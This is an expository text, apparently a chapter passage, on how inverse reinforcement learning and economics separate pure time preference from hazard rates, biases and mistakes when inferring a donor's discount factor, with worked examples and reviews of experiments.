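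A hyperbolic curve is poor evidence of a hyperbolic preference, because an uncertain hazard rate can also produce such a curve. But the mirror tasks offer a partial way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The experimenters know the reward in a mirror task, so any departure from the correct answer must come from the choice rule. To apply this to a delay task, a learner has to assume that people use the same choice rule in both.

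### Assumptions that let a learner infer mistakes

Researchers have responded to the problem by adding assumptions about how people choose, such as a short list of possible biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model a person who may have false beliefs, may discount hyperbolically, and may be naive or sophisticated about it. They take a grid of possible values for her utilities, her beliefs, the steepness of her discounting and the randomness of her choices, and use Bayes' rule to infer which combinations best explain her choices. They can infer, for example, that someone often eats at a restaurant because it is tempting when she is close to it, even though she would get more from a different one.

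This works because the list leaves out the contrived choice rules, such as acting from pure habit or always doing the opposite of what one wants. It also assumes that the real person is on the list, which the mirror results give a reason to doubt. If hyperbolic discounting is the only bias on the list that can make choices too insensitive to delay, the program will classify arithmetic errors as steep discounting. The list would need a separate entry for those errors, and the program would need data that distinguish them from steep discounting.

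Another approach is to learn the choice rule itself, as Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "promising first try" and describe two assumptions behind it. One is that people are close to noisily rational, as described by the softmax rule. The learner starts from that rule and adjusts a flexible model until it fits the person's behaviour. The other is that the learner can be trained on examples of how people choose when their rewards are known.

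A learner that starts by assuming near-rationality will infer that the donor cares less about future people, even if she is really short-sighted. A donor who values future people at 0.135 and chooses well already fits the data perfectly, so the data won't move the learner away from its starting assumption. Training on tasks with known rewards avoids this bias, and mirror tasks are one possible source of examples, but the choice rule must stay the same in tasks where the rewards aren't known.

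People may also choose badly because they are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who gets feedback after each action and improves over time. The answer depends on how she improves. Suppose first that she is "no-regret", meaning that the average amount she loses by not taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can find out which action is best for her by guessing that it is whatever she did last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is than the alternatives, because she will eventually stop choosing the inferior actions whether they are slightly worse or terrible.

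An observer can learn more from someone who keeps choosing by the softmax rule while her estimates of her own rewards converge to the truth. She still sometimes takes inferior actions, and how often she takes each one reflects how bad it is. In the simplest setting, where the state never changes, the observer counts how often she takes each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Its average error shrinks towards zero, provided it knows how random her choices are and what her rewards add up to.

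Both results assume that a person finds out how her choices turned out. That is reasonable for someone discovering which films she likes, but a donor will never see what her gift does in 50 years, so she has no feedback to learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1, so their theorems concern mistakes by someone who doesn't discount, and an observer can't use them to separate mistakes from discounting.

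### When the assumed discount factor is wrong

Applied work usually fixes the discount factor γ in advance, so the effect of a wrong value matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when a learner with a wrong model is still guaranteed to find a reward function that recommends the same best behaviour as the true one. Under the softmax rule, the guarantee survives a wrong value for σ, because the error multiplies all the rewards by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A wrong γ removes the guarantee for any choice rule that gives the same behaviour after potential shaping, provided that the person's actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate noted that they required exactly the same best behaviour, and presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to nearly correct recommendations.

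*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are almost unrelated. The paper shows that if the learner's discount factor γ is even slightly wrong, the reward function it learns is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

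Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the donor discounts by 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.96. Shaping her true reward r at her own 0.95, with some function h, doesn't change her behaviour, so the learner gives the same answer whether her reward is r or the shaped version. But at 0.96 the added terms no longer cancel, and they leave a difference of 0.01 × h(s′) each time she enters a state s′. When the fund is open, that difference is only 0.1 a year if h is 10, but 100 a year if h is 10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. The learner's single answer can't then be close to both rewards. Comparing rewards at 0.95 instead doesn't help, because the rewards that fit her behaviour under the learner's 0.96 then differ from each other in the same way.

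Wrong beliefs about transition probabilities, which include hazard rates, are just as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove a parallel theorem for a learner that has these probabilities slightly wrong. A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states that both results should apply to most models of behaviour.

These are worst-case theorems, and they depend on rewards as odd as the one with an h of 10,000, which gives the donor a huge reward for opening a fund and takes it back when she closes it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards, as long as it doesn't also rule out the true one. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong value does no harm. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds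 for hyperbolic discounting.

Economists already rule out most of these odd rewards by fixing the reward of an anchor action in every state, which leaves no freedom to choose h. A small error in γ then causes only a small error over one year, but the error compounds over longer periods. A learner that assumes γ is 0.96 infers that the donor's reward for giving the future household £500 is about £520, compared with £880 if it assumes 0.95.

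## Choosing data that can separate the components

A wrong discount factor does more damage over longer horizons, so a learner does better with data that reveal the factor than with a guess. It needs choices in which one reason for discounting changes while the others stay the same. An experimenter can write questions that do this, but a learner that has only records of everyday behaviour must look for events where it happened by chance.

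### Questions that change one component at a time

The weight W(t) is a product of four factors, so its logarithm is a sum. When the donor is indifferent between two sums of money, the later sum divided by the earlier one equals 1/W(t), which gives

log(later sum / earlier sum) = δt + ht + ηgt + κt

This has the form of a linear regression. The four yearly rates are the unknown coefficients, and each question supplies a row of numbers to multiply them by. A question about a 10-year delay supplies the row (10, 10, 10, 10), and one about a 50-year delay supplies (50, 50, 50, 50). The second row is five times the first, so adding it doesn't help determine how the total divides among the four rates.

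To separate the components, the experimenter has to set some entries in a table row to zero. She can tell the donor that the fund and the household will certainly be there in 50 years, which removes the hazard. She can say that the later household will be no richer than today's, which removes the growth effect. She can also choose recipients to whom the donor has equally weak ties at both dates, which removes partiality. The table shows how many pounds in 50 years the donor would need for each pound given up now.

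| What the experimenter stipulates | Row for (δ, h, ηg, κ) | Log ratio, Reading B | Ratio, Reading B | Ratio, Reading A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (50, 50, 50, 50) | 2.00 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Fund and recipients survive | (50, 0, 50, 50) | 1.75 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Recipients are no richer | (50, 50, 0, 50) | 0.95 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Ties are equally weak | (50, 50, 50, 0) | 1.30 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| All three | (50, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 7.4 |

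These numbers are illustrative. They follow from the rates assumed for the two readings, and nobody has given these answers.

Each component is the fall in the log ratio divided by 50. Under Reading B, the hazard is (2.00 − 1.75)/50, or 0.5% a year. The growth effect is (2.00 − 0.95)/50, or 2.1%, and partiality is (2.00 − 1.30)/50, or 1.4%. These three add up to the full 4%, so pure time preference is zero. Under Reading A, the stipulations don't change the log ratio, so the full 4% is pure time preference.

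The question with all three stipulations measures pure time preference directly, so it also tests whether the components add up. They might not if, for example, the donor suspects a disaster when told that people in 50 years will be no richer, and raises her hazard from 0.5% to 0.9%. Her ratio for that question would then be 3.2 instead of 2.6. The learner would estimate the growth effect at 1.7%, and subtraction would leave 0.4% for pure time preference. The question with all three stipulations guarantees survival, so it would still give a ratio of 1 and a pure time preference of zero, and the mismatch would show that the stipulations interact.

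The test misses a more likely problem: people may not believe what the experimenter tells them. Suppose the experimenter firmly promises survival, but the donor still believes in half of her 0.5% hazard. The learner then estimates a hazard of 0.25% and, by subtraction, a pure time preference of 0.25%. The last question gives the same estimate of pure time preference, because her remaining doubt raises that ratio to 1.13. The learner counts any doubt that remains after a stipulation as pure time preference, so the experimenter needs to ask separately what the donor believed.

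The components are also hard to estimate precisely, because each is a difference between two noisy answers. If each answer is typically off by about 20%, the error in a component at 50 years is about 0.6 percentage points a year, which is larger than the whole hazard. Averaging over 100 people would cut the error to about 0.06 points, but would give only the group's average. Asking about 200 years would cut one person's error to about 0.14 points, if her yearly rates stay constant for that long.

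### Events that change the future but not the present

In records of ordinary behaviour, no researcher has stipulated the terms of the choices, so economists rely on exclusion restrictions. They look for events that change what a person can expect later but not what she gets today.

Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, which insures older Americans for prescription drugs. Patients in one study paid 25% of any extra cost while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient who has spent $2,400 pays the same share of her next small prescription as one who has spent $1,000, but she is much closer to losing the subsidy. She will cut back before reaching $2,510 if she looks ahead, but only after crossing it if she ignores the future. The size of the early cut is evidence about her discount factor.

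Magnac and Thesmar turned this kind of reasoning into an equation. It uses a quantity called the surplus, which the learner can calculate for each state from the probability of the reference action:

m(s) = −log P(reference|s)

The surplus is how much more it is worth to choose freely in state s than to have to take the reference action there. If the person nearly always takes the reference action anyway, the surplus is close to zero. The value of arriving in a state is therefore its surplus plus the value of the reference action. Substituting this into the value equation gives

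log P(a|s) − log P(reference|s) = U(s,a) + γM(s,a)

M(s,a) is the surplus the person can expect next period if she takes action a now, minus the surplus she can expect if she takes the reference action now. U(s,a) contains everything else: the difference in immediate reward, and the discounted difference in what the reference action will be worth next period. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the learner knows two states in which U is the same. Subtracting the equation for one state from the equation for the other removes U and leaves

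γ = change in log odds / change in M

Suppose that in some years a charity announces that it will match next year's gifts from the donor's fund. The match doesn't change how much trouble it is to open the fund now. In years without an announcement, the donor opens the fund 50% of the time, and the next year she takes the money back 10% of the time, so the surplus is −log 0.10 = 2.30. With the match, she takes it back only 6.7% of the time, and the surplus is 2.70. If the fund is certain to survive, the match raises M by 0.40. She opens the fund in 59.4% of the years with an announcement, which raises the log odds from 0 to 0.38, so her discount factor is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95.

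This calculation rules out the explanation that she merely dislikes opening funds, because that dislike is the same with and without the announcement. It doesn't separate time preference from doubt about the fund's survival. If she gives the fund a survival probability of q, the expected surplus rises by only 0.40q, so the ratio of 0.95 is γ × q. The growth effect mostly stays out of the estimate, because a richer household would make her less keen to give in the second year, and those choices are in the learner's data.

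The method also works only over a limited time horizon, because it requires data on later choices. The learner calculated the surplus from what the donor did a year later. It will never have data on her choices in 50 years' time, so the reward has to include any benefit that arrives after her last decision, along with her discounting of that benefit.

### When several discount factors fit

The fund is an unusually easy case, because taking the money back ends the problem and U is just the reward for opening the fund. Usually U also depends on the distant future. It is the difference in value between taking action a now and taking the reference action now, when either is followed by the reference action next period and the best actions after that. Abbring and Daljord argue that people rarely face such a comparison, and that it is hard to think of natural events that change M without changing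 U. They point out that applied researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem as if it required only equal immediate rewards.

Abbring and Daljord study that simpler assumption directly. In the Medicare case, it says that a drug does the patient as much good when she has spent $2,400 as when she has spent $1,000. With the reward for the reference action set to zero, they get

change in log odds = γ × (A₀ + γA₁ + γ²A₂ + …)

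A₀ is the change in M from before. A₁, A₂ and so on are the corresponding changes in expected surplus further ahead, if the person keeps taking the reference action after her first choice. The learner can calculate all of these terms, but more than one γ can still match the observed choices, because some terms can be positive and others negative, so the right-hand side can rise and then fall as γ increases.

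In their example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit a 0.04 change in the log odds. Both fit because putting little weight on a large difference between the two states' futures can have the same effect as putting a lot of weight on a small one. The difference is smaller with the higher factor because the later effects partly cancel the earlier ones. If each period is a year, a benefit four years away keeps about 1% of its weight with the lower factor and 81% with the higher.

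Abbring and colleagues prove that the number of discount factors that satisfy an exclusion restriction is at most the number of states. Only one does when the reference action wipes out the effects of earlier choices, as when a bus company replaces an engine and its mileage starts again from zero. A second exclusion restriction can rule out some candidates, because the true discount factor has to satisfy both equations. If no discount factor satisfies both, something in the model is wrong. But a false restriction can also produce a wrong discount factor that fits perfectly, so the learner needs a reason from outside the data to believe the restriction.

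Present bias makes the estimation harder. Abbring and colleagues (2020, published 2025) show that two exclusion restrictions and at least three periods of choices are usually enough to narrow the present-bias factor β and the long-run discount factor γ to a finite set of pairs. With only two periods, the equations contain just the product β × γ. A third period adds a term in which β and γ play different roles, but that term is hard to measure. They simulated a million people with a β of 0.80 and a γ of 0.50, and recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. When they drew 100 random samples instead, the estimates were scattered along the curve β × γ = 0.40. Fitting an ordinary exponential model to the same kind of data gave a discount factor of 0.40.

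That uncertainty has large effects over longer delays. With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.5, a benefit ten periods away keeps 0.08% of its weight. If the learner swaps the two numbers, their product stays the same, but the benefit keeps 5.4% of its weight, about 69 times as much. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for direct signs of present bias, such as people changing their minds as a date approaches or paying to restrict their own future choices.

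They also mention an earlier estimate from households' margarine purchases, which shows why such numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. The price of a rival brand affects what a household will want to buy later, but not how much it enjoys the brand it buys today, so rival prices supply thousands of exclusion restrictions. The estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week, which would mean that a benefit four weeks away keeps less than 3% of its weight. The model assumes that households forecast margarine prices correctly. If they don't try to, their inattention will look like extreme impatience.

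### Other assumptions that narrow the answer

Economic theory often restricts the shape of a reward function, for example by implying that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) uses such restrictions to find or bound the discount factor. An equation, such as the rule that doubling all prices doubles costs, can narrow the discount factor to a few possible values. An inequality, such as the rule that higher profitability is never worse, gives a range. This inequality puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, or a yearly rate of roughly 16% to 38%, for farmers in one Iowa county who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Most studies assume a higher factor, between 0.9 and 0.99.

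Shape restrictions can also remove the need for an anchor action. One could reasonably assume that, for the donor, a larger gift to the same household is never worse than a smaller one. This assumption is about rewards, so it can help separate rewards from the discount factor, but it doesn't show how much of the discount factor comes from doubt.

Another approach is to watch people with the same reward function in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees choices under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. This works because a false reward fits both sets of choices only if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping under both discount factors or both sets of transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior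 Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward, the choices can't rule that reward out.

For the donor, the two environments could be two funds with different known risks. Suppose she opens a guaranteed fund 50% of the time and opens a second fund, identical except for a 50% chance of failing, 25% of the time. The trouble of opening a fund is the same for both, so it cancels. The log odds differ by 1.10, which must equal γ × 0.5 × 2.30, so γ is about 0.95. Unlike the matching announcement, this comparison separates time preference from the hazard, provided she believes the stated risks. But if γ were 1, she would open the risky fund 24% of the time instead of 25%, so the learner would need thousands of decisions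 to tell a 5% yearly rate of time preference from none.

The theorem by Cao and colleagues assumes the learner already knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It considers several people who want the same things but differ in how far ahead they look. For example, doctors may agree on what is good for a patient but disagree on how soon to take her off a ventilator. Each extra person adds more equations than unknowns, so fewer combinations of discount factors remain possible.

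Yao and colleagues tested this on three small simulated tasks, including one with a small reward nearby and a large one far away. They searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three people, a shared reward fitted everyone's choices only at the true discount factors. With two people, in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that fitted perfectly, and about 40% of those rewards gave poor results in new tasks. Even with three people, one of their two practical algorithms recovered only the order of the discount factors, not their values.

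This is hard to apply to donors because it assumes a shared reward. Two donors may differ both in pure time preference and in how much they care about their own generation. If one requires 4% a year and the other 3%, the learner can attribute the difference to time preference only by assuming that they agree on everything else. Yao and colleagues leave the case where both rewards and horizons differ to future work.

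Some researchers instead assume that the reward has a simple form. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, model it as a weighted sum of a few features of each state, and estimate the weights and the discount factor together. In one of their examples, an agent with a discount factor of 0.35 prefers a nearby reward of 1 to a more distant reward of 10. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a reward function that leads to a different first move. In simulated grid worlds, their estimates of the discount factor were generally within 0.03 of the true value, but the rewards in those simulations had the assumed form.

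A formula for the reward is also not enough to identify the discount factor if the learner is unsure how the random part of people's tastes is distributed. Abbring and Daljord cite work showing that a formula can do so when this distribution is known, as it is under the softmax rule. If the distribution could be almost anything, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the choices again.

When the reward is known, the learner can study beliefs instead, as in the earlier tennis example. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, analysed where professionals aim their serves. If servers and receivers were both playing optimally, every way of choosing directions would give the server the same chance of winning the game. They found that this was not the case, and that most elite servers could win significantly more often by choosing differently. An unusual preference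 is a poor explanation for this. The servers may have false beliefs about which serves work, or they may know what works and fail to do it, so the learner has to assume a choice rule before it can infer their beliefs, even with a known reward.

### When the best-fitting discount factor is not the person's own

A simple alternative, trying many discount factors and keeping the one whose learned reward best predicts people's choices, can select the wrong factor even when it predicts well. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show this in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated an expert with a discount factor of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world and gave two standard IRL algorithms different amounts of the expert's behaviour. For both algorithms, at every amount of data, a factor below 0.99 reproduced the expert's choices best.

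The reason is overfitting. When γ is zero, only immediate rewards matter, and few patterns of behaviour can be optimal. As γ approaches 1, almost any pattern can be optimal for some reward, so a learner with little data can easily find a reward that fits the choices it has seen but predicts others wrongly. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss that has two parts. The first comes from errors in the learned reward, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The second comes from using a γ below the true one. If the true γ is 0.99, lowering γ to 0.9 reduces a multiplier in the first part from 20,000 to 200, but raises the second part from zero to 90 times the largest possible reward. The best γ to use therefore depends on how much data there is.

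In the experiments, the best γ was high when data were very scarce, because looking ahead helped the learner predict what the expert would do in places it hadn't seen. The best γ fell with a moderate amount of data and rose again with more, although the expert's patience stayed the same. Xu and colleagues also chose γ by cross-validation, learning from 80% of the data and testing predictions on the rest. Learning with that γ matched the expert's behaviour better than learning with the expert's true γ of 0.99.

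This is a good reason to use a lower discount factor in a learner that only needs to imitate someone, but it doesn't show that the person is impatient. After 50 years, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of a benefit's weight, while 0.99 leaves 61%. A learner meant to measure how much the donor cares about the future should therefore estimate γ from choices where only the future changes, even if another value predicts her behaviour better.

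## Separating doubt about survival from time preference

The estimate of 0.95 from the donor's matched gifts was her pure discount factor multiplied by her probability that the fund would survive the year. If she thinks the fund has a 98% chance of surviving the year, her pure discount factor is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. If she has no doubt about the fund, it is 0.95. Either way, a benefit 50 years away keeps 7.7% of its weight. But if she learned that the fund was certain to survive, the weight would rise to 21% in the first case and stay at 7.7% in the second.

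### A hazard acts like a discount factor

Suppose that each year everything continues with probability q, and otherwise the process ends in a state worth zero. The value equation becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × q × Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where p now gives the chances of reaching each state if the process continues. The equation contains only the product γ × q, so every pair with the same product predicts the same choices. This holds as long as q is the same whatever the donor does. When one fund is riskier than another, q differs between her options and γ doesn't, which is why offering her two funds with known risks could separate them.

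Menahem Yaari added uncertain lifetimes to the economic theory of saving in 1965. Halevy (2005) explains in *Diminishing Impatience* that in models of this kind, the risk of death and time preference enter the utility function in the same way, so an outside observer sees only their combined effect. If δ is the rate of time preference and h(t) is the hazard of death at date t, the combined rate at that date is δ + h(t).

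### Hyperbolic curves from an unknown hazard

A constant hazard produces an exponential curve. In 1998 the theorist Peter Sozou showed that a constant hazard whose size is unknown can produce a hyperbolic one. Suppose the donor thinks that the hazard λ is fixed, but doesn't know its value. Her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so small hazards are more likely than large ones. To get her overall probability that the benefit survives to date t, she averages e^(−λt) over all the possible hazards:

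S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, with k in place of α. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* concludes that someone unsure of the hazard should weight each possible rate by its probability. If k is 4%, a benefit 50 years away keeps a third of its value, compared with 13.5% under a known hazard of 4%.

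The curve flattens because the longer a fund survives, the less risky it probably was to begin with. The expected hazard therefore falls from 4% at the start to 2% after 25 years and 1% after 75.

A hyperbolic pattern therefore need not reflect a bias, or even a preference about time. It may instead come from complexity, as the mirror tasks of Enke and colleagues showed, or from reasonable doubt about being paid. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend Sozou's argument to people who aren't risk-neutral. They find that an exponential discounter who doubts she will be paid can appear hyperbolic, and that greater risk tolerance typically makes her appear more so.

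The two explanations do predict different behaviour once time has passed. Take k to be 10% a year, and offer the donor either £100 for a household in 10 years or £150 for a household in 16 years. Today the offers are worth £50 and £58 to her, so she picks the later one. Ten years on, she can reconsider:

| Source of the hyperbolic curve | Value of £100 now | Value of £150 in 6 years | Choice after 10 years |
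|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic time preference | £100 | £94 | Switches to the £100 |
| Unknown hazard, updated after 10 years of survival | £100 | £115 | Keeps to the £150 |

A donor who doesn't know the hazard has lowered her estimate of it from 10% to 5% because the fund still exists. Halevy proves more generally that a person who updates by Bayes' rule keeps to her plans if and only if her pure time preference is exponential, however the hazard changes over time. When she keeps to her plans, her impatience diminishes with delay if and only if the hazard falls.

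A learner therefore needs to see the same person decide at two different times, but most experiments question each person only once. Even a reversal doesn't prove that her preference is hyperbolic, because she may have doubted that the fund would survive and failed to update that belief as time passed. If she keeps to her plan, the learner still can't tell how much of the remaining exponential discounting reflects the risk of the fund failing rather than time preference.

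### When only the present is certain

Sozou's donor treats a 78% chance of a benefit as worth 78% of the benefit, but many people give extra weight to certainty. They might be indifferent between a sure £100 and a 90% chance of £125, but when both chances are halved, prefer a 45% chance of £125 to a 50% chance of £100. Economists call this the certainty effect. Expected utility theory rules it out, because halving both chances leaves their ratio the same.

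Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, set out a model that Halevy published in 2008, which links this effect to present bias. Only the present is certain in the model, and in every later period there is a constant chance r that everything ends. The weight on a benefit at date t is

D(t) = δ^t × g((1 − r)^t)

Here δ is the pure discount factor for one period, not a yearly rate, and g converts a probability into the weight the person gives it. If g(p) = p, discounting is exponential. If instead g(1) = 1 but g(p) = 0.9p for any p below 1, every future benefit loses an extra 10% of its value because it is uncertain, and D(t) becomes the quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.9.

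With this g, a hazard of 1% a year and no pure time preference, £115 in 10 years is worth £94 now, so the person takes £100 now instead. If both payments are delayed by another 20 years, the £115 is worth £77 and the £100 is worth £74, so she waits for the £115. An economist who assumed that the payments were certain would conclude that she is present-biased, even though she has no pure time preference.

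The 2008 article wrongly claimed that diminishing impatience, meaning that people are most impatient about delays starting now, is equivalent to a condition on g that would also produce the common ratio effect. The common ratio effect is the same switch towards the larger prize when both chances fall in proportion, even if neither prize was certain to begin with. Saito's *Strotz Meets Allais* (2011) shows that the equivalence fails in one direction. The common ratio effect implies diminishing impatience, but Saito gives a g that produces diminishing impatience without the common ratio effect. He traces the mistake to a lemma in an earlier paper, and instead pairs diminishing impatience with the certainty effect. He pairs the common ratio effect with a stronger property, in which impatience keeps falling at every date.

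Chakraborty and colleagues found that this needed correcting too. For streams of consumption in separate periods, diminishing impatience over one-period delays does not guarantee the certainty effect, because that condition does not cover longer delays. Requiring impatience to diminish for delays of every length restores the link, apart from some borderline cases. For single rewards that can arrive at any moment, people show the certainty effect if and only if they show present-biased reversals.

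If the model is right, a learner can use choices between immediate gambles to estimate g, then predict how much present bias the person's doubts should cause. Any present bias beyond that needs another explanation. The prediction depends on the person treating a doubt about the future like a stated probability in a gamble.

### Experiments that vary risk and delay

In a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of participants preferred a sum of money now to 10% more in four weeks. Only 37% preferred the smaller sum when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When every payment had just a 50% chance of arriving, those shares fell to 39% and 33%, so the present bias almost disappeared. If people had simply preferred the present, adding the same risk to both payments should have made no difference. The money was hypothetical, though, so careless answers had no financial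 consequences.

In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) gave 80 students 84 decisions each and later paid each student for one of them. In each decision, a student divided 100 tokens between a payment in one week and a payment four or eight weeks after that. Each token was worth 20 cents if put toward the later payment and between 14 and 20 cents if put toward the earlier one. The experiment also varied the chance that each payment would be made, and separate rolls of a die at the end of the session determined whether the student would receive each one.

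According to the standard theory, discounted expected utility, only the ratio of the two payments' chances should matter, so students should divide their tokens the same way whether both payments are certain or both have a 50% chance. But 85% of students violated this prediction, and they did so in more than 80% of their opportunities. Students put everything on one date in 81% of decisions when both payments were certain, compared with 26% when both were risky.

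The students also favoured whichever payment was certain. When the chances of receiving the earlier and later payments rose from 50% and 40% to 100% and 80%, the share of the budget going to the earlier payment rose by 15 percentage points. When the later payment became certain instead, the earlier share fell by 16 points. Present bias can't explain that shift towards the later payment. However, the experiment didn't measure present bias directly, because even the earlier payment was a week away.

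The same journal published three comments on the paper in 2015. Cheung (2015) found that the effect disappeared when people chose from price lists instead of dividing a budget, and halved when a single lottery decided both payments. With two separate 50% lotteries, splitting the tokens raises the chance of getting something from 50% to 75%, so a cautious student has a reason to split them that is unrelated to certainty. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) showed that an existing theory of how people weight probabilities can explain the results, if people care about the combined risk of the two payments. Miao and Zhong (2015) ran a richer version of the experiment, and their results are better explained by a separation between people's attitude to risk and their willingness to shift consumption over time than by a taste for certainty.

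Schmidt, in *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences*, goes further, arguing that the 2012 results fit discounted expected utility after all because Andreoni and Sprenger confuse receiving income with consuming it. In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) maintain that payment risk can be mistaken for present bias. Cheung's results are the strongest evidence against the claim that people have a direct taste for certainty, but they don't make the learner's task easier. Whichever explanation is right, the learner can't remove the effect of a doubt just by dividing by its probability, because that effect depends on how people combine the risk with other risks.

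Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested immediate consequences using work instead of money. Online workers divided 360 small counting tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose how to divide them on the Monday before the first Wednesday, and again on that Wednesday, just before the work began. A present-biased person will put off more of the work when choosing on Wednesday than when choosing on Monday. Reddinger varied the chance that Wednesday's choice would be the one that counted, and analysed the choices of the 180 people who finished.

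| Chance that Wednesday's decision counts | Present-bias factor β, main estimate | β, pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 1.009 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.921 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.679 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.581 |

Present bias was much stronger when the decision was sure to count. The size of the difference is less clear, because the main estimate of β for decisions that were sure to count has a standard error of 0.19, and the pooled method, which Reddinger considers biased, gives a β twice as high. But the difference appears with both methods and is unlikely to be due to chance.

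Experimenters usually pay out one decision picked at random, so that people treat each decision separately. Reddinger's results suggest that this method hides much of the present bias people show when a choice is certain to take effect. A learner trained on such data would then overestimate how closely people stick to their plans. The results fit Halevy's model, in which risk removes the extra weight people give the present, but Reddinger didn't test which mechanism was responsible.

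### Learning the discount function from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods fix the discount function and learn the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl do the reverse. Their method takes the reward and the environment's dynamics as given, and infers a person's discount function from the times at which she switches from one action to another. At the moment of switching, the two actions must be equally valuable to her. The algorithm therefore searches for the discount function that minimizes the difference between their values across all the observed switches.

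They describe discounting as survival, with a more general version of Sozou's curve:

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀

The person's beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution, where α₀ determines the shape and β₀ the scale. The expected hazard at date t is α₀/(β₀ + t). Sozou's curve is the case where α₀ is 1. It works for a single reward, but Schultheis and colleagues prove that it gives infinite value to an endless stream of rewards that never fall below some positive amount. They use values of α₀ above 1 to avoid this.

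In one of the two tasks that Schultheis and colleagues simulated, a person can spend her income at once or invest it for interest. She spends at first, when everything might soon end, and invests later, when surviving has made her more confident. The researchers added noise to the switching times and compared a grid of values for α₀ and β₀. The best fits were close to the true values in both tasks. The researchers didn't test the method on people.

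Even a perfect estimate of this curve would not show whether a hazard or impatience produced it, because the equation for the person's best action contains only a single rate for each date. Schultheis and colleagues interpret the whole rate as a hazard.

The curve can still put an upper limit on pure time preference. If pure time preference is constant and the hazard can't be negative, it can't exceed the lowest total rate at any date. Suppose the learner finds an α₀ of 2 and a β₀ of 20 years. The total rate is 10% at the start, 4% after 30 years and 2% after 80, so pure time preference is at most 2%. But the formula makes the rate approach zero regardless of the data. If the observations stop after 30 years, they support a limit of 4%, and any tighter limit comes from the choice of formula.

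### Three kinds of doubt

A person might discount a future benefit because she may be dead by then, because someone may break the promise to deliver it, or because the people it is meant for may never exist. Halevy's 2005 model treats death and broken promises alike, which is reasonable for someone saving for herself, but the differences matter for a donor.

A person's risk of dying reduces the value to her of money she would receive later, but it doesn't make a gift to another household in 50 years any less useful. A learner that estimates her discount rate from choices about her own income may wrongly discount benefits to other people for her risk of death. If that risk adds 1 percentage point a year to the rate, the mistake reduces the weight on benefits to strangers 50 years from now by 39%.

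Doubt about a promise applies to both gifts and income, but an insurer or a more reliable fund can reduce it. The hazard of a broken promise probably falls over time, because a promise kept for a year is less likely to fail in the next week than a new one. The risk of death rises with age after childhood, but Halevy shows that people who are unsure how frail they are may still expect a falling hazard if living longer reassures them enough.

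Doubt that future people will exist is what matters most for gifts to distant generations, and in surveys about saving future lives. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out. The chance of surviving a century is then

e^(−0.001 × 100) = 0.905

or about 90%. Stern listed this 0.1% as the rate of pure time preference, though in the terms used here it is entirely a hazard rate. It was an assumption, not an estimate from anyone's choices. The Treasury's broader 1% for catastrophic risk would leave only 37% after a century.

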